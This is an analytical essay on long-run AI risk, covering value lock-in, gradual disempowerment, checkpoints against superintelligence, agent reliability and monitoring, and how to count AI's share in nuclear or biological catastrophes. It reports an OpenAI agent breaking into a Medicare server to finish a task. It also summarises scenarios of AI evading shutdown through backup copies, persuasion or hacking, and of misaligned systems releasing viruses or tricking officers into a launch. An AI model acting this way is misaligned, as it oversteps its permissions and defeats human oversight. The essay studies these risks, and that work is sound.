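The first possibility is an institution run by AI systems whose goals are copied and checked. In one possible design, described by Finnveden and colleagues, the founders store a detailed record of their goals in many places, along with the AI systems that understand it, and use error correction to keep every copy exact. When a hard decision comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks what to do. Several copies with different briefings can vote, which cancels out random changes in their values. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill compares consulting these copies to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

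Finnveden and colleagues are confident that such an institution could preserve the information and, if it began with uncontested military and economic power, defend itself. They are less sure that its AI systems would keep pursuing the goals, because nobody has identified every way their values might drift. The founders would also have to solve alignment first. If they failed but kept building more powerful systems, Finnveden and colleagues think the likely result would be rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

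Second, those in power might never die. AI systems do not age, and medicine might eventually stop ageing in people too. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to closely imitate his mind, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

A third possibility is that people design their successors. A ruler who could choose the preferences of every new being would hardly need surveillance, because the population would sincerely support the regime. MacAskill also sees a danger without a dictator. Some moral progress may depend on new generations growing up with fewer of their parents' convictions, and it could stop if people design their successors to share current norms.

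Finally, the institution might have no effective rivals, either because it governs the whole world or because defence has become so much easier than attack that nobody can conquer anybody else. In the second case, several powers could survive indefinitely, each keeping roughly what it started with.

Some of these mechanisms depend on somebody wanting permanence, but most have a version that could plausibly arise by drift.

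| Source of change that disappears | With a deliberate actor | By drift |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting goals | A ruling group tests every new AI system against the original | Companies copy and test their systems just to make them dependable |
| Death and succession | A leader uses medicine or a digital copy to stay in office | AI systems in ordinary posts never retire |
| New generations | A regime designs beings that will support it | Many developers separately build in the values of their time |
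| Rivals | One group takes over the world | Technology comes to favour defence, so existing divisions persist |

Finnveden and colleagues think that values might stabilise without much effort if all major technologies already existed, people did not die of old age, AI systems could easily be aligned with any goal, and no goal gave its holders a competitive advantage. These conditions are demanding, and a world that met them all would probably have changed a great deal first.

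Human disempowerment could last even if nobody's goals were stable. AI systems might fight, change their values and replace one another for thousands of years without people ever regaining influence, just as the rise and fall of human empires never gave power to chimpanzees. Only the gap in ability between people and the systems around them has to persist. Lasting disempowerment could therefore happen unintentionally more easily than lasting tyranny, which needs somebody to hold on to power. Competition among AI systems also leaves people some hope, since one faction might find it useful to take their side, or might care about them.

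Some early evidence bears on whether beliefs could become fixed without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn again from text those users write. The paper studies this loop with a mathematical model and with simulated groups of agents built from language models. It also examines WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The diversity of concepts in those conversations dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new GPT versions, and it stayed lower afterwards.

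This fits the hypothesis, but other explanations fit too. A new version may attract different users, or existing users may bring it different tasks. WildChat's users agreed to let researchers keep their conversations in return for free access, so they may not resemble other people. People could also use a narrower range of concepts in a chat window without holding a narrower range of beliefs, and about a year of data is too little to show whether a change will last for centuries. The study's contribution is to show how one might look for the loop.

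### Chances to intervene

One popular objection is that people would have many chances to stop a disaster before it became permanent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this objection from the writings of several sceptics. According to this objection, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had built it, given up control of the resources it needs, fully automated the economy, given it access to weapons of mass destruction and failed to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to avoid an all-powerful doomsday computer is simply not to build one. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors add that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity as long as it depended on people for energy and computer chips.

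Swoboda and colleagues find little protection in the last four of these checkpoints. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and store backup copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. The first is more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to stop. Models have developed abilities that their makers did not predict, and the tools for examining a model's internal workings can mislead. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

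Much of this reply depends on the AI being superintelligent. A system that was excellent at programming but poor at persuasion or long-term planning would have fewer ways to get around the later checkpoints. Those checkpoints are therefore more useful if AI improves slowly and unevenly, as Carlsmith's argument allows, than if it improves as quickly as MIRI expects.

Having many checkpoints helps less if they all fail for the same reason. If ten checkpoints each have an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping a disaster, at least one will work about 97 per cent of the time. If the same commercial pressure determines the result at all ten, the overall chance could be close to 30 per cent. The failed pause suggests that competition affects many decisions at once, though a single voluntary request is weak evidence of what governments could do after a serious accident.

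Swoboda and colleagues mostly equate existential risk with extinction, so they do not test the objection against gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment would have thousands of checkpoints, because every contract and staffing decision is a chance to stop. But none of them looks important enough to be the place to stop, and stopping gets harder over time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could happen through a series of small and apparently sensible decisions. Once people's livelihoods depend on AI systems, switching them off becomes prohibitively expensive, and a country that removed AI from its armed forces would be vulnerable to countries that had not.

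Trained staff and working alternatives would make it easier to stop relying on AI systems, but a government would have to pay for them throughout the years when those systems worked well, which is when the spending would be easiest to cut.

### Unreliable agents

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) accepts that AI could do lasting damage but thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely for now, because AI agents are too unreliable. The usual way of reporting results hides this unreliability. An agent that succeeds at a task 80 per cent of the time has a 99.8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (1 − 0.2⁴), but only a 41 per cent chance of succeeding all four times (0.8⁴).

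Skorburg cites a test on real tax work in which the best models were right 78 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but right five times in a row only 29 per cent of the time. That is almost exactly 0.78⁵, as expected if errors occurred at random instead of clustering in a few difficult cases. Skorburg also cites a study of 15 models by Rabanser and co-authors, which found that large gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

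Companies have responded by giving agents little freedom. Pan and co-authors surveyed and interviewed people who build agents for practical use, and found that 68 per cent of the deployed agents they could measure took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A takeover would require far longer stretches of competent work, such as running a criminal business for months without getting caught, or behaving well until robots could replace every human supply chain.

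The arithmetic supports Skorburg if a single mistake ends the attempt. A plan with a hundred steps, each 99 per cent reliable, works only 37 per cent of the time. If a system can notice its errors and try again, however, the relevant figure is closer to 99.8 per cent than to 41. Which calculation applies depends largely on whether the people monitoring the system catch a failed attempt and shut it down. Unreliability protects them much less if failures go unnoticed or look like ordinary software faults, so the reliability argument is partly an argument for good monitoring. Skorburg also expects the gap between ability and reliability to close, which would make this protection temporary.

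Skorburg worries that organisations may make AI agents reliable by rebuilding human work to suit them. Waymo's driverless taxis similarly started where conditions suited them, in parts of suburban Phoenix with new roads, a regular street grid and dependable sunshine, and only later moved to harder conditions. An insurance company might replace its open-ended interviews with standard forms that an agent can process, and close the department that handled unusual cases. Ten years later, it might find that nobody remembers how to judge a claim that does not fit the form. Skorburg considers handovers like this, which people cannot easily reverse, the most plausible source of lasting existential risk from AI.

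Unreliability could also slow this process down. An agent that needs a person to check its work every ten steps still depends on people, which, in Kulveit and colleagues' account, gives institutions a reason to serve them. Slow harm becomes more likely only if organisations hand over work before agents are good enough to do it alone, because the savings are immediate and the errors appear later or fall on somebody else. Pan and co-authors found that three-quarters of the teams they studied still relied mainly on people to check their agents' work. If that fraction fell much faster than reliability improved, it would be a sign that organisations were handing over work before the agents were ready.

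## How can a long-run risk be told apart from a near-term AI harm?

People who write about AI often sort risks into "near-term" and "long-term", which confuses when a harm begins with how long it lasts. The insurance company that closes its department for unusual cases may reject valid claims within a year and lose the skill to judge them within ten, so its decision would belong under both headings.

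### When a harm begins and how long it lasts

Separating the two questions gives four combinations.

| | Lasts days or years | Lasts for much of civilisation's future |
|---|---|---|
| **Begins within a few years** | An AI system that controls a city's traffic lights fails for a day | A government uses AI surveillance and AI-run police to make itself impossible to remove |
| **Begins in a century** | A far more advanced system mismanages a harvest, and food is short for a year | Superintelligent systems, first built in the 2120s, take control from people for good |

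A government that could never be removed does not clearly count as either a near-term or a long-term harm. Its victims would begin to suffer within a few years, and their descendants might suffer for as long as people exist.

A long-run risk is therefore the risk of a lasting change, whenever it begins. The starting date has little effect on the total loss. In the invented million-year future, where each year is worth one unit, a permanent 1 per cent drop removes 9,999.95 units if it begins in five years and 9,999.5 if it begins in fifty. The date matters mainly because people have ten times as long to prevent the later drop.

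The phrase hides other distinctions too. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, identify four choices behind researchers' use of the labels:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to study problems that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
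- **Extremity:** whether to study effects of every size or mainly the very large ones.

Treating these choices as one has led people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already.

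All four choices are matters of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, today's AI could have very lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that need large amounts of data might change privacy norms in the longer run.

Prunkl and Whittlestone's list still partly mixes the two questions in the grid, because an effect in the distant future could either start late or start now and persist. They mention persistence among the things that the labels conflate, but they do not make it a separate dimension.

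### Scope, severity and recoverability

Assessors usually judge a harm by its scope (how many people it affects), severity (how badly it affects them), and recoverability (whether they can recover). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) combines these criteria to rank risks from individual and local harms, through catastrophic risks, to existential ones.

No single test is enough. A faulty software update could stop computers on every continent for a day before engineers fixed it. The harm would be worldwide, but it would not change society's long-run course.

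Severity has a similar weakness. Death in a self-driving car crash is about as severe as harm to a person can be, and it is irreversible, but civilisation carries on as before. The test therefore has to be whether society as a whole can recover. Even then, a permanent change may be trivial, like Tarsney's buried object.

Severity is especially misleading at the start of a slow change. If something made every year 0.01% worse, hardly anyone would notice in the first year, but the losses over the million-year future would add up to 100 units. The worldwide computer failure would destroy about 0.0014 units, even if it wiped out half of that day's value. Neither loss is anywhere near existential, but a change that starts out slight can also grow.

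The tests work better together because scope and severity determine how far the graph of society's trajectory drops, while recoverability determines how long it stays down.

How an assessor classifies a harm can easily depend on what they assume about recovery. Grey and Segerie class AI surveillance that supports authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophic risk, one from which people can generally recover. They class a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk. Both descriptions could fit the same regime in its first year. To choose between them, an assessor needs to know whether the surveillance would stop people from ever removing the regime.

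### Three present cases

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read some of the server's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file.

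The damage was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes the information on the site as non-sensitive. Nobody can undo the agent's reading of the files, but Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, was repairing the server within days of seeing OpenAI's warning. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also promised money for cyber defence and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

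A second breach alone would not show a lasting change in society's course. Stronger evidence would be a series of breaches that governments took longer and longer to discover, or agents that kept their access after people tried to remove them. It would also be worrying if public agencies came to depend so heavily on AI systems that they could not disconnect one that misbehaved.

The harm to young workers is larger but harder to measure. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a 19 per cent employment gap between Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI and those the same age in less exposed jobs. The figure is relative to the two groups' earlier trends, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of these young people have lost their jobs because of AI.

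An article by 冷眸 (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* ("Young people's predicament is not just that it's harder to find work"), reports that the gap was about 15 per cent in July 2025. It grew mainly because employers hired fewer beginners, with layoffs playing a smaller part. The economists have reason to be cautious about blaming AI, because the gap narrows when they allow for education and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use.

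*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026. This result and the payroll study's could both be right, because a graduate who gives up on programming and takes a less exposed job widens the employment gap without becoming unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that unemployment was related to whether an occupation allows remote work, which suggests another possible cause. However, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), an earlier version of the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their results held up when they left out occupations that people can do remotely.

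Employers can start hiring beginners again, although some of the people they passed over may never make up the lost years. Lost experience would take longer to restore than hiring. As 冷眸 points out, beginners used to develop judgement by searching for information, writing first drafts and filling in spreadsheets, and AI now does much of this work.

Economists could check for lasting damage by following the same people as they age. If the gap stays among 22- to 25-year-olds, each group is catching up later, but if it moves with them, reaching 30-year-olds in the early 2030s and 40-year-olds in the early 2040s, the loss of experience is lasting. So far, experienced workers show no comparable gap. Even a permanently smaller profession would affect society's trajectory mainly if it left people less able to steer their own institutions, as in gradual disempowerment.

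Campaigns also used AI-generated advertising in the November 2026 US elections. An AI-generated picture of a farm may harm nobody, but a fabricated video of a candidate can mislead voters about what that candidate believes. Once voters know such videos exist, a politician can also more easily dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) names personalised political advertising as a way AI could gradually manipulate public opinion. However, the number of advertisements is poor evidence of harm, because much political advertising changes few minds.

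Some of the damage is easy to repair in principle. Opponents can rebut a false video, legislators can require labels, and voters can replace every member of the House of Representatives two years later. Trust may recover more slowly. Researchers could show people genuine and fabricated clips after each election and record which they believe. If belief in the genuine clips fell each time, the harm would be accumulating.

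People governed themselves before film existed, so even a permanent loss of trust in video need not change a country's long-run course. Stronger evidence of a long-run risk would be candidates winning office through deceptive advertising and then changing the rules so that nobody could vote them out.

### What a repairable incident can reveal

The Medicare breach was repairable, but it is good evidence that an AI agent may ignore a boundary to finish a task. As far as the published record shows, nobody told the agent to break in. When it failed to get the data from one agency, it turned to another and got past that agency's restrictions. However, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and there was no evidence that it had kept its access. The breach is therefore much weaker evidence that an agent would try to gain lasting power.

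The incident also exposed weak safeguards. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. The company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, later found that existing procedures suited malicious attacks but not novel incidents like this one.

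Almost twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the warning. The delay did little damage because the agent had already finished. An agent that was copying itself onto other computers would have had those twelve weeks to spread. The incident is therefore relevant to whether people would have time to intervene, which is one condition for recovery, but it doesn't show whether they could have removed such an agent once they found it.

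A long record of repaired incidents is limited evidence about long-run risk. Grey and Segerie cite the AI Incident Database, which contains more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. None led to extinction or the collapse of civilisation. If each incident had the same independent chance of doing so, and that chance were above about 0.3 per cent, the probability of seeing no such outcome would have been less than 5 per cent. But the chance may change, because future incidents may involve more capable systems with access to more of the economy. The database also could not include an incident that caused extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

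### Could ordinary harms add up to a permanent one?

Kasirzadeh argues against treating existential risks and everyday harms as separate. She cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, distinguished his worries from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks a harm that is not existential by itself can still be part of an existential catastrophe.

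She contrasts two hypotheses. According to the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence, leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. According to the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this accumulation to climate change, where each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

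Kasirzadeh compares the two using systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. She divides the path to catastrophe into four stages.

1. **Initial perturbation.** Something goes wrong in one place, such as a software bug in a single AI model.
2. **Network propagation.** The effects spread along existing connections, as when one trading error sets off automated responses across a market.
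3. **Compounding or cascading.** The effects grow as they spread. One AI system may build on another's mistake, or a disturbance may circle back and strengthen itself.
4. **Catastrophic transition.** Beyond some threshold, a small push abruptly changes the whole system, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

In the decisive version, one superintelligence starts the process and can reach almost every part of society. Each resource it gains helps it gain more, and nothing counteracts this growth. In the accumulative version, many AI systems disturb different parts of the economy, politics and the armed forces. The disturbances interact, and society gradually loses its ability to correct them.

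Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative version with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, personalised propaganda and fake evidence have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

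In one scenario, a deliberate AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents sets off a wider collapse that nobody planned. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI faults that had seemed minor disrupt healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

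The scenario makes it plausible that harms people could manage separately could combine into a global catastrophe, but it does not establish that the collapse would be permanent. The story ends while the wars are still spreading. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely challenging and that irreversible collapse is a real possibility, but she does not explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding over the following centuries.

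She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ruining humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But these largely recovered, so the example is much better evidence that harm can spread quickly than that it can be permanent.

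Interconnection could still make recovery harder, because a worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected neighbours to send help or preserve knowledge. This would not necessarily prevent rebuilding for good. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis in which a collapse without recovery is considered possible but extremely unlikely.

The surveillance in the scenario may be more likely than the blackouts to make the harm permanent. If one of the governments of 2040 won the wars and kept its surveillance, it might be able to detect every later attempt to remove it from power. Kasirzadeh does not develop this ending. She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential. The MISTER scenario supports that version much better than the existential one.

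### Telling accumulation from ordinary damage and repair

Every society suffers damage and repairs it, so a growing list of AI harms does not show that the harms are accumulating. A simple model with invented numbers makes the difference clearer. Suppose AI causes 2 units of damage a year, and each year people repair a fraction *r* of the damage left over from before:

damage next year = (1 − *r*) × damage this year + 2

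If AI adds 2 units of damage a year and people repair a fraction *r* of the total each year, the damage eventually levels off at 2/*r*. At a repair rate of 10 per cent, it never exceeds 20 units, however many incidents there are, so a society that would break down at 30 units is safe. If the repair rate then falls to 5 per cent, the damage rises towards 40 units and passes 30 after fourteen years, even though AI does no more harm each year than before.

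More damage per year could also push society over the threshold. But Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends especially on the falling repair rate, because she expects each disruption to weaken society's ability to correct the next. Her diagram shows partial recoveries along a worsening trend. An investigator could look for a falling repair rate by comparing how long people take to recover from shocks of similar size. In the example, halving the repair rate raises the time needed to repair half of any damage from under seven years to more than thirteen.

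Kasirzadeh suggests a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She acknowledges that nobody has yet identified reliable warning signs that a threshold is near. Even if society passed the threshold, whether the change was permanent would depend on how quickly people could rebuild.

The three present cases resemble the insecurity, economic and manipulation parts of MISTER. They would form a single accumulating harm only if damage in one area slowed repair in another. For example, young people who cannot find a first job might lose trust in public institutions and then ignore official corrections of fabricated videos. Researchers could test this by checking whether corrections work less well in places where young workers' job prospects have worsened the most.

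The Medicare breach may instead raise the repair rate. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government has accepted 18 recommendations and plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly. The repair rate will have risen if the next such breach comes to light within days instead of twelve weeks.

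## How should AI's share in a nuclear or biological catastrophe be counted?

Most catastrophes have several causes. If AI helped to make an engineered virus that ended civilisation, biologists could list the disaster under pandemics and computer scientists under AI. Anyone who added the two lists would count it twice.

### Three causal roles

AI could play three different roles in an engineered pandemic.

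AI is the source of the catastrophe if it starts with an AI system's own behaviour. For example, researchers might ask an AI system that runs a vaccine laboratory to produce difficult strains to test their vaccines on. The system breeds a strain far more contagious than anyone wanted, and the strain escapes.

AI is a risk factor if it makes a danger from another source more likely or more severe. For example, an AI system might explain to a terrorist group why its attempt to make a deadly virus failed. The group would have existed without AI, but it might never have succeeded.

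An AI system can also use biotechnology to do harm. A misaligned system might release a virus to weaken the people who could shut it down. AI is the source of this catastrophe too, but identifying biotechnology as the means helps us find another way to prevent it. Better-guarded laboratories could stop the system even if nobody had corrected its goals.

A nuclear war could also fit any of these descriptions. An AI warning system could report an attack that isn't happening, AI that tracks submarines could make a nervous government fire first, or a misaligned system could trick officers into a launch.

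Sienicki and Sienicki use slightly different categories. They distinguish between harm driven by AI systems themselves and harm that AI enables people to do, and add a "sociotechnical" category for harm that arises from the way people, institutions and machines interact. They warn against treating these categories as independent risks, because they overlap.

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten for unaligned AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics, but a virus released by a misaligned system could count towards either estimate. Two people who agree on the probability of every possible disaster could therefore give different figures for AI because they classify such cases differently. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that his estimates are only a guide to the right order of magnitude, so small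 differences of this kind would not contradict them.

### Measuring a risk factor

Ord measures a risk factor by comparing the total existential risk at the factor's present level with the total if the factor were at its minimum:

contribution of *F* = P(catastrophe | *F* as it is) − P(catastrophe | *F* at its minimum)

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Ord guesses that ruling out war between great powers for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He puts the total risk at one in six, so the threat of such a war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. This is far more than the risk from asteroids, so people who ease tensions between China and the United States may be doing more to prevent an existential catastrophe than people who track asteroids.

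How much a factor adds to existential risk depends heavily on which danger it raises. Ord considers a one-in-twenty chance of extreme climate change that would make natural pandemics ten times as dangerous. He estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from natural pandemics at one in 10,000 per century, so this would add less than 0.005 percentage points. Raising the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth would add about 0.3 percentage points, roughly seventy times as much.

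Estimates can also match by coincidence while measuring different things. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, by the pseudonymous forum writer poppinfresh (2022), puts the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100 at 1 to 2 per cent, similar to Ord's figure. But it separates three paths: international tension can raise other risks without a war, a war can destroy civilisation directly, and a war can leave the survivors too weak to withstand a later disaster. The calculation leaves out the first path because its size, and even its direction, are too uncertain, since tension might also lead governments to build better defences. Ord's measure includes that path, since part of the benefit of the imaginary button is that governments would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.

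It is hard to say what the minimum is for AI. It could be a world without machine learning, or one in which development stops at today's systems. In the second case, the harm from today's systems would appear on both sides of the subtraction and cancel out.

The measure also leaves out some of AI's possible benefits. *Total existential risk* points out that a technology can increase existential risk while bringing humanity closer to achieving its potential, and a measure of risk alone counts only the added risk. AI could also lower some risks, such as by helping scientists develop vaccines. *Existential risk factor* calls anything that makes an existential catastrophe less likely a "security factor". AI could be a risk factor for one danger and a security factor for another, so its net contribution to existential risk could be smaller than the risk it adds.

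### Is existing AI already a risk factor?

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) propose that AI does not have to reach human level to raise existential risk. Systems that already exist, or that developers have a clear path to building, can in their view make other catastrophes more likely, and they diagram the ways this could happen.

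Several paths in the diagram involve rivalry between states. An AI arms race could increase tension and make a war between great powers more likely, and governments at war might use nuclear weapons or develop biological ones. Even without a war, the race could divert money and attention from other dangers and encourage developers to neglect safety. AI's effects on cybersecurity are also part of these paths, because an advantage in attack or defence changes how states treat one another.

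AI could also contribute to a catastrophe through social media. AI systems choose which posts people see, and they often favour those that provoke anger or confirm what people already believe. People who come to distrust health officials may refuse vaccines or ignore a quarantine. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the false claims that spread during the COVID-19 pandemic and argue that the same could happen in a deadlier one. Disagreement over basic facts could also stop governments from acting on climate change.

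Other connections are more direct. Someone could use AI to design a pathogen, AI surveillance could make a repressive regime permanent, and training large models produces carbon emissions.

The evidence is strongest for the early steps in these paths. Surveillance technology has spread to many countries, and misinformation circulated widely during COVID-19. The evidence that these steps lead to extinction or permanent collapse is much weaker. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no probabilities, and they describe the use of AI to design pathogens as speculative. They also set aside most of AI's benefits, so their paper cannot establish whether AI raises existential risk overall.

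They tentatively suggest studying relations between states first, because these affect five of the six dangers in their diagram, while surveillance affects only one. They rightly call such comparisons "speculative at best". Five connections that each add 0.01 percentage points of risk matter less than one that adds a full point.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that they were unlikely to trigger one directly. Leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and human oversight provides a further check. This is a good reason to keep the estimate for the path through war low, but not to treat it as negligible, because on Ord's scale even one percentage point is a large contribution.

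Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make it plausible that existing AI is a risk factor, but they don't establish how much risk it adds. For biological weapons, that depends partly on how much AI helps people who could not otherwise make them, which researchers have since tried to measure.

### Counting the same risk twice

The following numbers are invented. They give the chance of an existential catastrophe this century in four versions of the world.

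| | No advanced biotechnology | Advanced biotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| **No advanced AI** | 0% | 1% |
| **Advanced AI** | 2% | 6% |

If people have both AI and biotechnology, the risk is 6 per cent. Removing AI lowers it to 1 per cent, a reduction of 5 percentage points. Removing biotechnology instead lowers it to 2 per cent, a reduction of 4 points. Both figures are correct by Ord's measure, but they add up to 9 points, which is more than the total risk.

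AI alone accounts for 2 points and biotechnology alone for 1. The other 3 come from the interaction between them, so removing either technology eliminates all 3. Adding the two reductions together therefore counts those 3 points twice.

The savings can also add up to less than the total. If two unrelated dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent. Removing either danger saves only 9 percentage points, because in some cases the other would have ended civilisation anyway, so the two savings add up to 18. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths study how the benefit of reducing one risk depends on the others, and they say the effect is very small when all the risks are close to zero. But an interaction like the one between AI and biotechnology can matter even at low probabilities.

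The Shapley value, a common way to divide a shared total, gives each factor the amount it adds, averaged across every order in which the factors could arrive. If AI arrives first, it adds 2 points and biotechnology then adds 4. If biotechnology arrives first, it adds 1 point and AI then adds 5. AI's average is 3.5 points and biotechnology's is 2.5, which add up to 6. With two factors, this is the same as splitting the interaction equally.

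The equal split is a convention, and the result depends on how finely one divides the causes. Suppose we count biotechnology as two techniques, one for making DNA and one for growing viruses, and neither is dangerous without the other. The 3-point interaction now needs three ingredients, so each gets 1 point of it. AI's share falls from 3.5 to 3, and the combined share of the two biological techniques rises from 2.5 to 3, although nothing in the world has changed.

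Shapley shares are still useful for reporting. A government that publishes a single table of existential risks needs entries that add up to the total, and the equal split provides them without implying that either technology was more to blame.

### What a decision needs

Policymakers choose between particular measures and cannot remove AI or biotechnology outright, so what matters is how much risk each measure would remove.

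To compare some measures, suppose that misaligned systems cause all of the 2-point risk from AI alone. Suppose also that 2 points of the 3-point interaction come from people who use AI to make a virus, and 1 point comes from misaligned systems that use a virus against people. That 1 point includes only cases in which the system would have failed without biotechnology. If the system would have found another weapon, the risk counts as risk from AI alone, even if the system used a virus.

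| Measure | Risk from AI alone (2 points) | Risk from biotechnology alone (1 point) | People using AI to make a virus (2 points) | AI systems using a virus (1 point) | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research that halves the risk from misaligned AI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Vaccines and air filters that halve every biological risk | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Controls that keep AI away from the tools for making pathogens, and work 80% of the time | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

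AI has the larger Shapley share, but safety research, the measure aimed at AI, removes the least risk because it does nothing about terrorists whose AI system obeys them perfectly. The vaccines and filters work no matter who made the virus. The controls remove the most risk because half of the total risk depends on the link they break.

Costs could change the ranking. In an online discussion of the study by Elga and colleagues, one commenter suggests choosing the measure that removes the most risk for its cost. If the controls cost twice as much as the safety research, the research is the better choice, because it removes 1.5 points of risk while the same money spent on the controls removes 1.2.

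We also cannot simply add the benefits of different measures. Once the controls are in place, only 0.6 points of the interaction remain, and the vaccines and filters would remove another 0.8 points instead of 2. Together the two measures remove 3.2 points, less than the 4.4 from adding their separate figures in the table.

Ord proposes in *The Precipice* that if people have no idea which risks are easier to reduce, the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's share of the total. *A critique of The Precipice*, a competition entry by four writers, objects that Ord doesn't justify this principle and that its apparent original source states it only as a conjecture. It also argues that people do know something about which risks are easier to reduce. Scientists understand biological threats fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas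 nobody has a precise account of how misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe. That would be a reason to spend more on pathogens than their share of the risk suggests, but poor understanding can also mean that easy discoveries remain to be made, so it doesn't settle how to divide the money.

### Whether compound risks belong under "AI existential risk"

One could reserve the phrase "AI existential risk" for catastrophes that AI could cause without help from another dangerous technology, which would make the causes clearer. If organisations use AI for nearly everything, almost any future disaster will involve it somewhere, and a category that includes them all would do little to help a government decide what to fix. Under the narrower definition, virologists would deal with pandemics and specialists in deterrence with nuclear war, and nobody would count those risks again under AI. Ord similarly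 worries that once people count indirect contributions from risk factors of any kind, they may persuade themselves that whatever they already wanted to work on reduces existential risk.

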